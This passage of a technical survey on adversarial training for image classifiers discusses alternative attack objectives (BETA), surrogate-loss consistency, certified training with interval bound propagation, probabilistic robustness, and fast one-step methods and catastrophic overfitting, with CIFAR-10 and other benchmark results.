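PGD training is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the loss that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues give the two players different objectives:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\big], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \max_{j \ne y} \big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

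The defender still minimises cross-entropy because that loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits how large the error can be. Raising an upper bound need not raise the error, so the attacker instead maximises the gap between a wrong logit and the correct one. This gap is positive only if the prediction is wrong, so a perfect search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

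Attacks on logit gaps already existed for testing, including the C&W attack and a 2019 attack by Gowal and colleagues that targets each class in turn. Robey and colleagues brought the idea into training with an algorithm called BETA (best targeted attack):

1. For each wrong class $j$, start a separate perturbation at a random point in the ball.
2. Take $K$ gradient steps that increase $z_j - z_y$, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, and project back into the ball after each.
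3. Keep the perturbation with the largest final gap.
4. Take one training step on the weights to reduce cross-entropy at that input.

In the three-class example, the gap is $\log(0.32/0.36) = -0.12$ under A and $\log(0.50/0.45) = 0.11$ under B, so BETA keeps B. A smoother variant trains on every class's perturbation, weighted by its gap, instead of discarding all but one.

Searching separately for each wrong class takes much more computation than PGD training. With ten steps per search on CIFAR-10, the nine searches and the update take 91 passes, compared with 11 for PGD training. On CIFAR-100, separate searches would bring the total to 991.

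Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy at the end of training and at the checkpoint that did best on validation data. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
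| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA and PGD training are equally robust under APGD, though BETA has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. They differ more by the end of training, when accuracy under PGD-40 has fallen by 6.5 points for PGD training and 0.2 for ten-step BETA.

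Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, is an artefact of attacks that maximise the wrong quantity. Their evidence covers one architecture and one dataset. BETA uses far more computation per attack, and the comparison includes no cross-entropy attack with as many passes, so it cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of a more thorough search. The comparison also omits the full AutoAttack.

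The attack works well for testing trained models. On nine leading RobustBench models, thirty steps of BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. AutoAttack's targeted attack, also cut to thirty steps, did at least as well on all nine, so trying each wrong class separately seems to matter more than the exact formula for the gap. Neither attack can replace the gradient-free Square Attack when a model masks its gradients.

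### Which losses are consistent under attack

Changing the attacker's objective does not solve a second problem, which lies in the defender's loss. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for any data distribution, a classifier's error approaches its minimum whenever its loss does. In ordinary two-class problems, a convex loss $\phi$ of the margin is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downward there, as the logistic and hinge losses do. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss of the margin is consistent once an attacker can move the inputs.

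Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. For a continuous, non-negative loss that never rises with the margin and tends to zero, adversarial consistency holds if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big] < \phi(0)$$

A convex loss always fails this test, because its average over $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at zero.

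The proof that such losses fail uses a simple problem in which the loss can approach its minimum while the robust error stays at 100%. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, with each label equally likely at every point, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a constant classifier achieves. Suppose instead that a classifier's score is $+1/n$ at the centre of the ball and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100% for every $n$. But as $n$ grows, the worst-case loss, $\phi(-1/n)$, approaches $\phi(0)$, the lowest value possible. For the logistic loss at $n = 100$, it is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693.

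Losses that pass the test penalise scores near zero. One is the $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(0, 1 - \alpha/\rho))$, which is 1 for negative margins $\alpha$ and falls linearly to 0 at $\alpha = \rho$. In the coin-toss problem, a constant score of $\rho$ has an average loss of one half, while the classifier with tiny scores has a loss of 1. A sigmoid shifted to the right also passes. However, the $\rho$-margin loss is flat for all misclassified inputs, so gradients cannot correct them.

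This failure occurs even with two classes, where cross-entropy and the logit gap rank perturbations identically, so BETA does not remove it. BETA's formulation guarantees that the attacker looks for real errors and that the defender minimises an upper bound on them, but these guarantees are weaker than consistency.

Like the striped example in the section on TRADES, the coin-toss problem is very different from image classification. A convex loss can still be consistent for particular distributions, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) studies when it is. In the theorems, the classifier can also be almost any function, not just one that a particular network architecture can represent.

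### Smooth adversarial losses

In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) require consistency only within a given set of models, such as networks of a fixed architecture. No continuous loss can have even this property for every distribution, as earlier work showed for linear models. They therefore rely mainly on the realisable case, in which some model in the set has zero robust error. To justify this, they note that networks easily reach 100% adversarial accuracy when trained on the training and test sets together.

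With two classes and a score $h$, suppose $\Phi$ never increases and its slope is never steeper than $\nu$. The worst-case loss then satisfies

$$\max_{x'} \Phi\big(y h(x')\big) \;\le\; \Phi\big(y h(x)\big) + \nu \Big| y h(x) - \min_{x'} y h(x') \Big|$$

The right side is a smooth adversarial loss, with a clean term and a penalty on how far an attack can lower the margin. For many classes, let $g(x)$ be the list of gaps between the correct logit and each wrong one. The algorithm, called PSAL (principled smooth adversarial loss), minimises

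$$\sum_{k \ne y} \Phi\big(g_k(x)\big) + \nu \max_{x'} \|g(x') - g(x)\|_2^2$$

The derivation gives the unsquared distance, but the experiments square it. On CIFAR-10, they use $\Phi(t) = \log_2(1 + e^{-t})$ and $\nu = 1$. In the earlier mild example, where the two gaps shrink by 1.03 and 0.34, the clean term is 0.56 and the penalty is $1.03^2 + 0.34^2 \approx 1.17$. This penalty is similar to the one in adversarial logit pairing but, unlike that one, does not change when a constant is added to all the logits.

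Awasthi and colleagues prove that, in the realisable case and under a further condition on the loss, a model's robust error is at most the amount by which a related worst-case loss exceeds its minimum. PSAL's training loss is an upper bound on that worst-case loss, so the robust error is also at most the training loss minus the minimum worst-case loss. This bounds the robust error but doesn't show that minimising the training loss minimises the robust error.

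TRADES has a bound of its own, but minimising its loss can still miss a classifier with zero robust error. Awasthi and colleagues construct a problem with linear classifiers where this happens for every value of $\lambda$. Minimising a smooth loss built on the $\rho$-margin loss does find that classifier. The construction proves that such failures exist, but not that they occur on images.

The experiments compare PSAL with a well-tuned version of TRADES on the same networks, averaged over three runs:

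| Dataset and network | TRADES clean | PSAL clean | TRADES AutoAttack | PSAL AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% | 86.07% | 55.19% | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% | 86.71% | 56.70% | 57.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.63% | 57.05% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% | 62.25% | 29.93% | 30.63% |
| House numbers, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% | 94.31% | 57.84% | 58.08% |

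PSAL is ahead in every row, by 1.3 to 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 to 0.7 points of robust accuracy. The standard deviations under AutoAttack are 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the lead was 2.7 points under a forty-step PGD attack on the logit gap but only 0.7 under AutoAttack, so the weaker attack overstated PSAL's advantage. The gains are real but small, and the experiments don't show whether they come from the property that motivated the loss.

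### Bounding the worst loss from both sides

Whatever quantity the attacker maximises, PGD reports the loss at one particular perturbation. The true worst loss is at least that high, so PGD training minimises a lower bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an upper bound instead. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and works out a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ gives

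$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

and an activation such as ReLU is simply applied to both ends of each range. At the last layer, the lowest possible correct logit minus the highest possible wrong one gives a worst-case gap, and cross-entropy on these gaps is the IBP loss.

For the linear classifier in the first section, IBP gives a range of $0.5 \pm 0.3$, whose lower end is exactly the worst margin of 0.2. IBP loses this precision in deeper networks. If two hidden units both equal a pixel that can vary from 0.3 to 0.5, and the output is their difference, the output is always 0, but IBP gives a range from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ because it treats the two units as varying independently.

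Networks trained this way are easier to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes a correct prediction. It can never exceed the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack can never fall below it. Training on the IBP bound alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, however, so recent methods combine the two bounds:

- **SABR** runs PGD to find an adversarial input, then applies IBP only to a small box around it that lies inside the full ball. A box as large as the ball gives IBP training, and a box of size zero gives PGD training.
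- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the two losses, $(1-\alpha) L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$.

Neither combined loss is a true upper bound, so the proof of robustness has to come from a verifier after training.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the PGD half of MTL-IBP. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network with PGD or a close variant and then freezes it. A student with the same architecture minimises

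$$(1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\hat x)\big) + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$$

where $\hat x$ is an attack on the student. The first term has the same gradients as cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as soft labels. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead, without limit. With a teacher that outputs $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, the ideal gap between the first two logits is $\log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$, and the student gains nothing by exceeding it. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gentler target combines better with IBP.

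The table compares published results on CIFAR-10 for seven-layer convolutional networks. CC-DIST, which De Palma introduced in 2026, also uses a robust teacher, but the student copies the teacher's hidden features instead of its output.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
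| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

Mixing the bounds helps most at the small budget, where SABR gains 7.6 points of certified accuracy and 10.4 points of clean accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, all five methods differ by at most 0.6 points in certified accuracy. Over three random seeds at that budget, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.90. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast the output can change with the input, reached 40.39%.

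AutoAttack results for AD-CERT and its teachers show what certification costs:

| CIFAR-10 budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that the teacher is easy to fool. At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the only proven limits for the teacher are about 0% and 41.99%. The student's range is much narrower, but its accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's on clean images and 5 points lower under AutoAttack.

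Training takes little compute by the standards of this field. IBP adds about one pass to PGD training, AD-CERT adds a forward pass through the teacher, and the 8/255 recipe uses only one attack step. Verification is slow. At 2/255, it took about three days, compared with about seven hours for training the student.

### Training against typical perturbations

All of these methods count an input as a failure if a single allowed perturbation fools the network. Probabilistic robustness instead measures the probability that the prediction stays correct when the perturbation is drawn at random from a chosen distribution, such as Gaussian noise.

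Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a lower bound on this probability. Written in terms of cross-entropy $L$, it amounts to

$$\text{probabilistic robustness} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{average } L \text{ under the noise}}{\text{lowest } L \text{ at any misclassified input}}$$

When the network misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least $\log 2$. The fraction of noisy copies that the network misclassifies is therefore at most the average loss divided by $\log 2$. An average loss of 0.07 under the noise guarantees that the network classifies at least about 90% of the noisy copies correctly.

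Their method, PAT, searches for each training input by Langevin dynamics, taking gradient steps with random noise added to each. The search starts from a random image and lowers $c_1\|x' - x\|_2^2 - c_2 L(\theta, x', y)$, so it favours inputs that are close to the original and have a high loss, but it doesn't confine them to a fixed ball. Training then minimises cross-entropy on these inputs, with weights proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$ so that inputs with higher loss count less.

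In the exact version of the theory, these weights cancel the effect of the attack, and the method reduces to training on noisy images. The practical version stays much closer to ordinary adversarial training. With $\beta = 0.001$, an input with a loss of 5 gets 99.6% as much weight as one with a loss of 1. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit the weights with raising probabilistic robustness by up to 3 points. Such a small change in weighting seems unlikely to have that effect, and they don't report how much the results vary between runs.

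They compared ResNet-18 networks on both datasets. The last column uses 100 random perturbations per image at a noise scale of 0.2, or about 51 brightness levels:

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 44.94% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 45.91% | 77.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT | 82.44% | 32.53% | 30.51% | 80.62% |
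| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 21.18% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 53.56% | 26.74% | 22.66% | 56.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | PAT | 53.54% | 17.50% | 14.87% | 59.78% |

Some values in the last column exceed clean accuracy, so they cannot be shares of all test images. PAT leads on this measure, but on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under PGD-20 is 13 points lower than that of PGD training. At half the noise scale, PAT leads PGD training on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points. Each PAT attack also takes 100 steps, compared with 10 for the other methods.

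The weaker goal is adequate when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with sensor noise, an occasional error is tolerable, and the test noise resembles the noise in use. If errors are very harmful, 100 samples per image are too few, because they would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand draws. The goal is inadequate against an attacker. If 5% of random perturbations fool the network on some image, an attacker who only guesses needs about 20 tries on average, and one who follows the gradient usually needs far fewer.

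## Can training use a cheaper attack than many steps of PGD?

Ten-step PGD training uses eleven forward-backward passes per weight update, and ten of them go to the attack, whichever loss it maximises. Researchers have reduced this computation by reusing gradients, taking a single attack step, or replacing the attack with a penalty on the shape of the loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the better one-step methods come within three points of PGD training, and some with extra loss terms come within half a point. But a model trained with one-step attacks can lose all its robustness within an epoch.

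### Reusing gradients

One backward pass can compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels together, but PGD training uses only one of the two each time. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both. Their method, free adversarial training, repeats each batch $m$ times in a row:

1. Add the current perturbation to the images and run one forward and one backward pass.
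2. Update the weights with the weight gradient. Move the perturbation by $\epsilon$ along the sign of the pixel gradient and clip it to the allowed set.
3. After $m$ rounds, go to the next batch and keep the perturbation as its starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total computation the same as in ordinary training. But the perturbation is always slightly out of date, because its gradient is computed before the latest weight update, and the network sees the same images $m$ times in a row.

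With $m = 8$, a wide residual network reached 86.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.8% under PGD-20 after 785 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training reached 45.8% under the same attack and took 5,418 minutes. With $m = 2$, robust accuracy was only 33.9%. Raising $m$ to 10 did not improve robustness further and lowered clean accuracy by two points.

YOPO (you only propagate once), which Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces the computation needed for the attack. A pixel perturbation affects the network only through the first layer, so YOPO runs one full pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, holds this gradient fixed, and takes several steps that recompute only the first layer. With five full passes and three first-layer steps after each, the perturbation gets 15 updates. The same five passes also supply the weight gradients. The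 first-layer steps become less accurate as the perturbation moves, since the true gradient at the first layer's output changes with it. Zhang and colleagues reported robustness comparable to PGD training in a quarter to a fifth of the time.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, noticed that free training closely resembles FGSM training, which researchers had dismissed as useless against PGD. One difference is that free training rarely starts its attack at the clean image. They therefore added a random start to FGSM:

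$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \text{uniform}[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$$

With $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, this method, usually called FGSM-RS, trained a CIFAR-10 network in 12 minutes. The network had 83.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy under a fifty-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

Training with a single-step attack matched the 45.8% robust accuracy published for PGD training, which had taken 4,966 minutes. Most of the time saved came from a faster training recipe with a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same recipe, free training took 21 minutes and reached 46.2%, while seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. Single-step training was nearly six times faster than seven-step PGD training with this recipe, but its robust accuracy was 4.6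 points lower.

When Wong, Rice and Kolter raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy fell to zero.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses while accuracy under the one-step training attack stays high or rises. The collapse happens within an epoch, whereas robust overfitting is gradual.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5%. Between two consecutive checkpoints during the collapse, it fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0 over the same interval, so the training attack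 no longer approximated PGD. A weak test can miss the collapse, since accuracy under three-step PGD with small steps rose to 86%.

The collapsed network is vulnerable at points between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plotted the decision boundary and found that a new one had appeared along the FGSM direction. A short step crosses into a wrong class, and a longer one comes out the other side. Figures from *SORA* show the effect on CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 and attacked at other budgets:

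| Attack budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |

The PGD-trained network becomes less accurate as attacks get larger, but the FGSM-trained network doesn't follow this pattern. It classifies 84% of images correctly with no attack, 38% after a step of three brightness levels, and 91% after a step of five.

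For example, suppose the loss rises by 0.3 per brightness level at the clean image, but its slope falls steadily and reaches $-0.3$ after eight levels. The loss then peaks at four levels, 0.6 above its starting value, and returns to that value at eight. FGSM uses only the initial slope, so it takes the full eight-level step and returns an image with no higher loss than the clean one. PGD takes small steps and turns back at the peak.

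From then on, the network in effect trains on easy images, and little pushes it back towards robustness. Pan tested this by moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its initial value.

It is less clear why the loss becomes curved. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse on purpose. They added to every CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern that identified its class, then trained with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which training on the original images was stable. Very weak patterns had no effect. Strong patterns gave high robustness, since no allowed perturbation could hide them. Training collapsed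 when the patterns were about as strong as the attack.

In one run, the network used both the pictures and the patterns until about epoch 8. After the collapse, it relied on the patterns alone, as an ordinarily trained network did. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut that lets the network use features that are easy to learn but not robust. The experiment shows that such features can cause a collapse, but it can't identify which features of unaltered photographs do so. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a related account, in which the network overfits to the training attack much as a backdoored model responds to a planted trigger.

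### More noise or a smaller step?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps FGSM in the region where the loss is close to linear. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, a step of $1.25\epsilon$ followed by clipping changes each pixel by about $0.89\epsilon$ in root mean square, compared with $\epsilon$ for plain FGSM. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM collapsed at budgets above 6/255, and adding the random start (FGSM-RS) raised that limit only to 9/255.

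Later results don't fit this explanation well. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the clipping from FGSM-RS, which makes the perturbation longer, but accuracy under fifty-step PGD with ten restarts rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training stayed stable up to 11/255.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws noise from $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$, takes a step of $\epsilon$ from there, and clips only to valid pixel values. A pixel can therefore change by up to $3\epsilon$, and the root mean square change is about $1.53\epsilon$. Training on larger perturbations than the threat model allows tends to lower clean accuracy. In the experiments reported in *SORA*, N-FGSM had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than FGSM-RS (79.1% against 82.6%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.5 points higher. It needs no extra passes, so it has become the usual baseline for low-compute adversarial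 training.

### Penalising a curved loss

Another remedy acts on the loss surface directly. GradAlign, the method of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, compares the input gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point nearby and adds

$$\lambda \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

to the FGSM training loss. If the loss were linear around the image, the two gradients would be equal and the penalty would be zero. But a weight update on this penalty has to differentiate through the input gradients themselves, which is slow. In Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, a comparison of over twenty fast methods, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, while N-FGSM took 32 and PGD training 117. The two one-step methods had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (48.0% and 47.8%). On Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger images in 200 classes, GradAlign took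 longer than PGD training.

Some penalties replace training on attacked images. CURE (curvature regularisation), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2018, minimises the clean loss plus a multiple of

$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2$$

where $z$ is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and $h$ is a small step. The difference approximates $h$ times the second-derivative matrix multiplied by $z$, so the penalty measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction FGSM would take. The network never trains on an adversarial example. It became fairly robust, but less so than with PGD training: Croce and Hein's AutoAttack evaluation gave the published CURE model 38.5%, compared with 44.0% for the original PGD-trained model.

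Low curvature alone doesn't make a network robust, because a loss can be perfectly linear and very steep. Local linearity regularisation (LLR), which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises both properties. For any perturbation,

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\le\; |\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)| + |L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)|$$

The first term on the right measures steepness and the second the departure from a straight line. LLR searches for the perturbation with the largest departure, then minimises the clean loss plus both terms at that point. The search needs only a few steps because the penalty keeps the loss surface close to linear. The published model, which uses a larger network than the CURE model, had 52.8% accuracy under AutoAttack.

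ELLE, a 2024 method, checks linearity without input gradients. It picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared gap between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the first two. The check takes three forward passes. ELLE was unreliable in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% over three CIFAR-10 runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run must have failed almost completely.

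### SORA's adaptive step

SORA (second-order adaptive) shortens the step when the loss curves, instead of flattening the loss. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues developed it in *SORA*, where they describe catastrophic overfitting as "epsilon overfitting". If every training attack has the same length, the network can learn to lower the loss only at that distance. The table of attack budgets above shows such a network, and they found the same pattern on other datasets. They argue that N-FGSM works because its noise varies the size of the perturbation.

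The warning signal PertAlign is the cosine similarity between two input gradients. One is the gradient $g$ at the random starting point, which every one-step attack computes. The other is the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image, which takes little extra computation because the weight update's backward pass only has to continue through the first layer to the pixels. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The cosine that GradAlign uses fell at the same time, but computing it requires extra passes.

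SORA sets its step size with a closely related ratio. With $p$ for the sign of $g$, a quadratic approximation of the loss along $p$ peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio $r$ is the slope at the end of a step of size $\alpha$ divided by the slope at the start. In the earlier example, the slope went from 0.3 to $-0.3$ over eight levels, so $r = -1$ and the best step is $8/2 = 4$ levels, which reaches the peak. If the loss is linear, $r = 1$ and the step should be as long as possible.

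One round of training goes as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball and compute $g$.
2. Draw a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and $\alpha^*$, and move each value along the sign of $g$. Clip only to valid pixel values.
3. Compute the loss at this point and run the backward pass, which gives the weight gradient and $g'$.
4. Update the weights, then use a running average of $r$ to set $\alpha^*$ for the next batch.

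The method needs no extra pass because each batch uses the previous batch's estimate. The practical formula replaces the numerator $\alpha$ with the constant 0.02 and caps $\alpha^*$ at $2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the cap applies whenever the average of $r$ is above about 0.68. At $r = 0$, the largest step is about five brightness levels.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so adapting the step hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue in nine classes, it adjusted the step constantly. The table gives means over three runs at 8/255, all with a PreActResNet-18. PGD-2 is PGD training with two attack steps.

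| Method | Forward / backward passes | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 / 2 | 82.61% | 42.48% | 0.00% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 82.40% | 42.49% | 20.67% | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 79.05% | 43.95% | 21.75% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 21.56% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
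| PGD-2 | 3 / 3 | 83.78% | 42.30% | 20.72% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 11 / 11 | 79.37% | 46.15% | 22.88% | 77.62% | 50.70% |
| TRADES | 12 / 11 | 78.45% | 46.50% | 22.77% | 75.25% | 48.28% |

SORA needs as many forward-backward passes as N-FGSM and less than a fifth as many as ten-step PGD. On the two CIFAR datasets, it matches N-FGSM in robustness and is about a point ahead in clean accuracy. On PathMNIST, SORA avoids the collapse seen with N-FGSM and GradAlign. But two-step PGD training, which needs one more pass than SORA, is 5.3 points more robust there, with similar clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide residual network, SORA has 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 16.6% for N-FGSM, although SORA's clean accuracy is six points higher.

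SORA's lead on PathMNIST comes partly from tuning, since Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to help choose SORA's constants. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's advantage is that the same setting works on both datasets.

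The method's ablations also only partly support the epsilon overfitting account. PGD accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without the adaptive step, which adjusts to the curvature. Removing the random step for each pixel, an extra source of variety, lowered it only to 45.4%.

### The gap that remains

Pan and Yao give every method the same network, 100 epochs of training, label smoothing and averaging of the weights over time. The last row is a newer method that Pan tested under the same protocol:

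| Method | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |
| Free training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 min |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
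| Reset to average | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |

N-FGSM scores 1.0 to 2.7 points lower than PGD training and takes little more than a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10. The benchmark also lists a PGD model at 44.33%, which most of the one-step methods beat, but that model apparently lacks the weight averaging they used. Some collapses during training don't show in the scores, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. Even plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 this way.

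The methods that close the gap add terms to the loss. NuAT penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of differences between clean and attacked logits across a batch. It does very well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the other two datasets. Pan combines a similar term with a squared distance between clean and attacked logits. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. To fix this, Pan measures PGD accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. No run collapsed with this fix, but the result is sensitive to the threshold. On one run, waiting for a 10-point drop gave a final accuracy of 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

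Pan's small lead over PGD on the two harder datasets doesn't show that one attack step is as good as ten, because the losses also differ. The PGD reference model uses plain cross-entropy, while Pan's loss also penalises changes in the logits, much as TRADES penalises changes in the probabilities. A fair test would use the same penalty with a multi-step attack. Pan also tuned the penalty's coefficients separately for each dataset, and on CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 11.2% to 27.15% across the settings tried.

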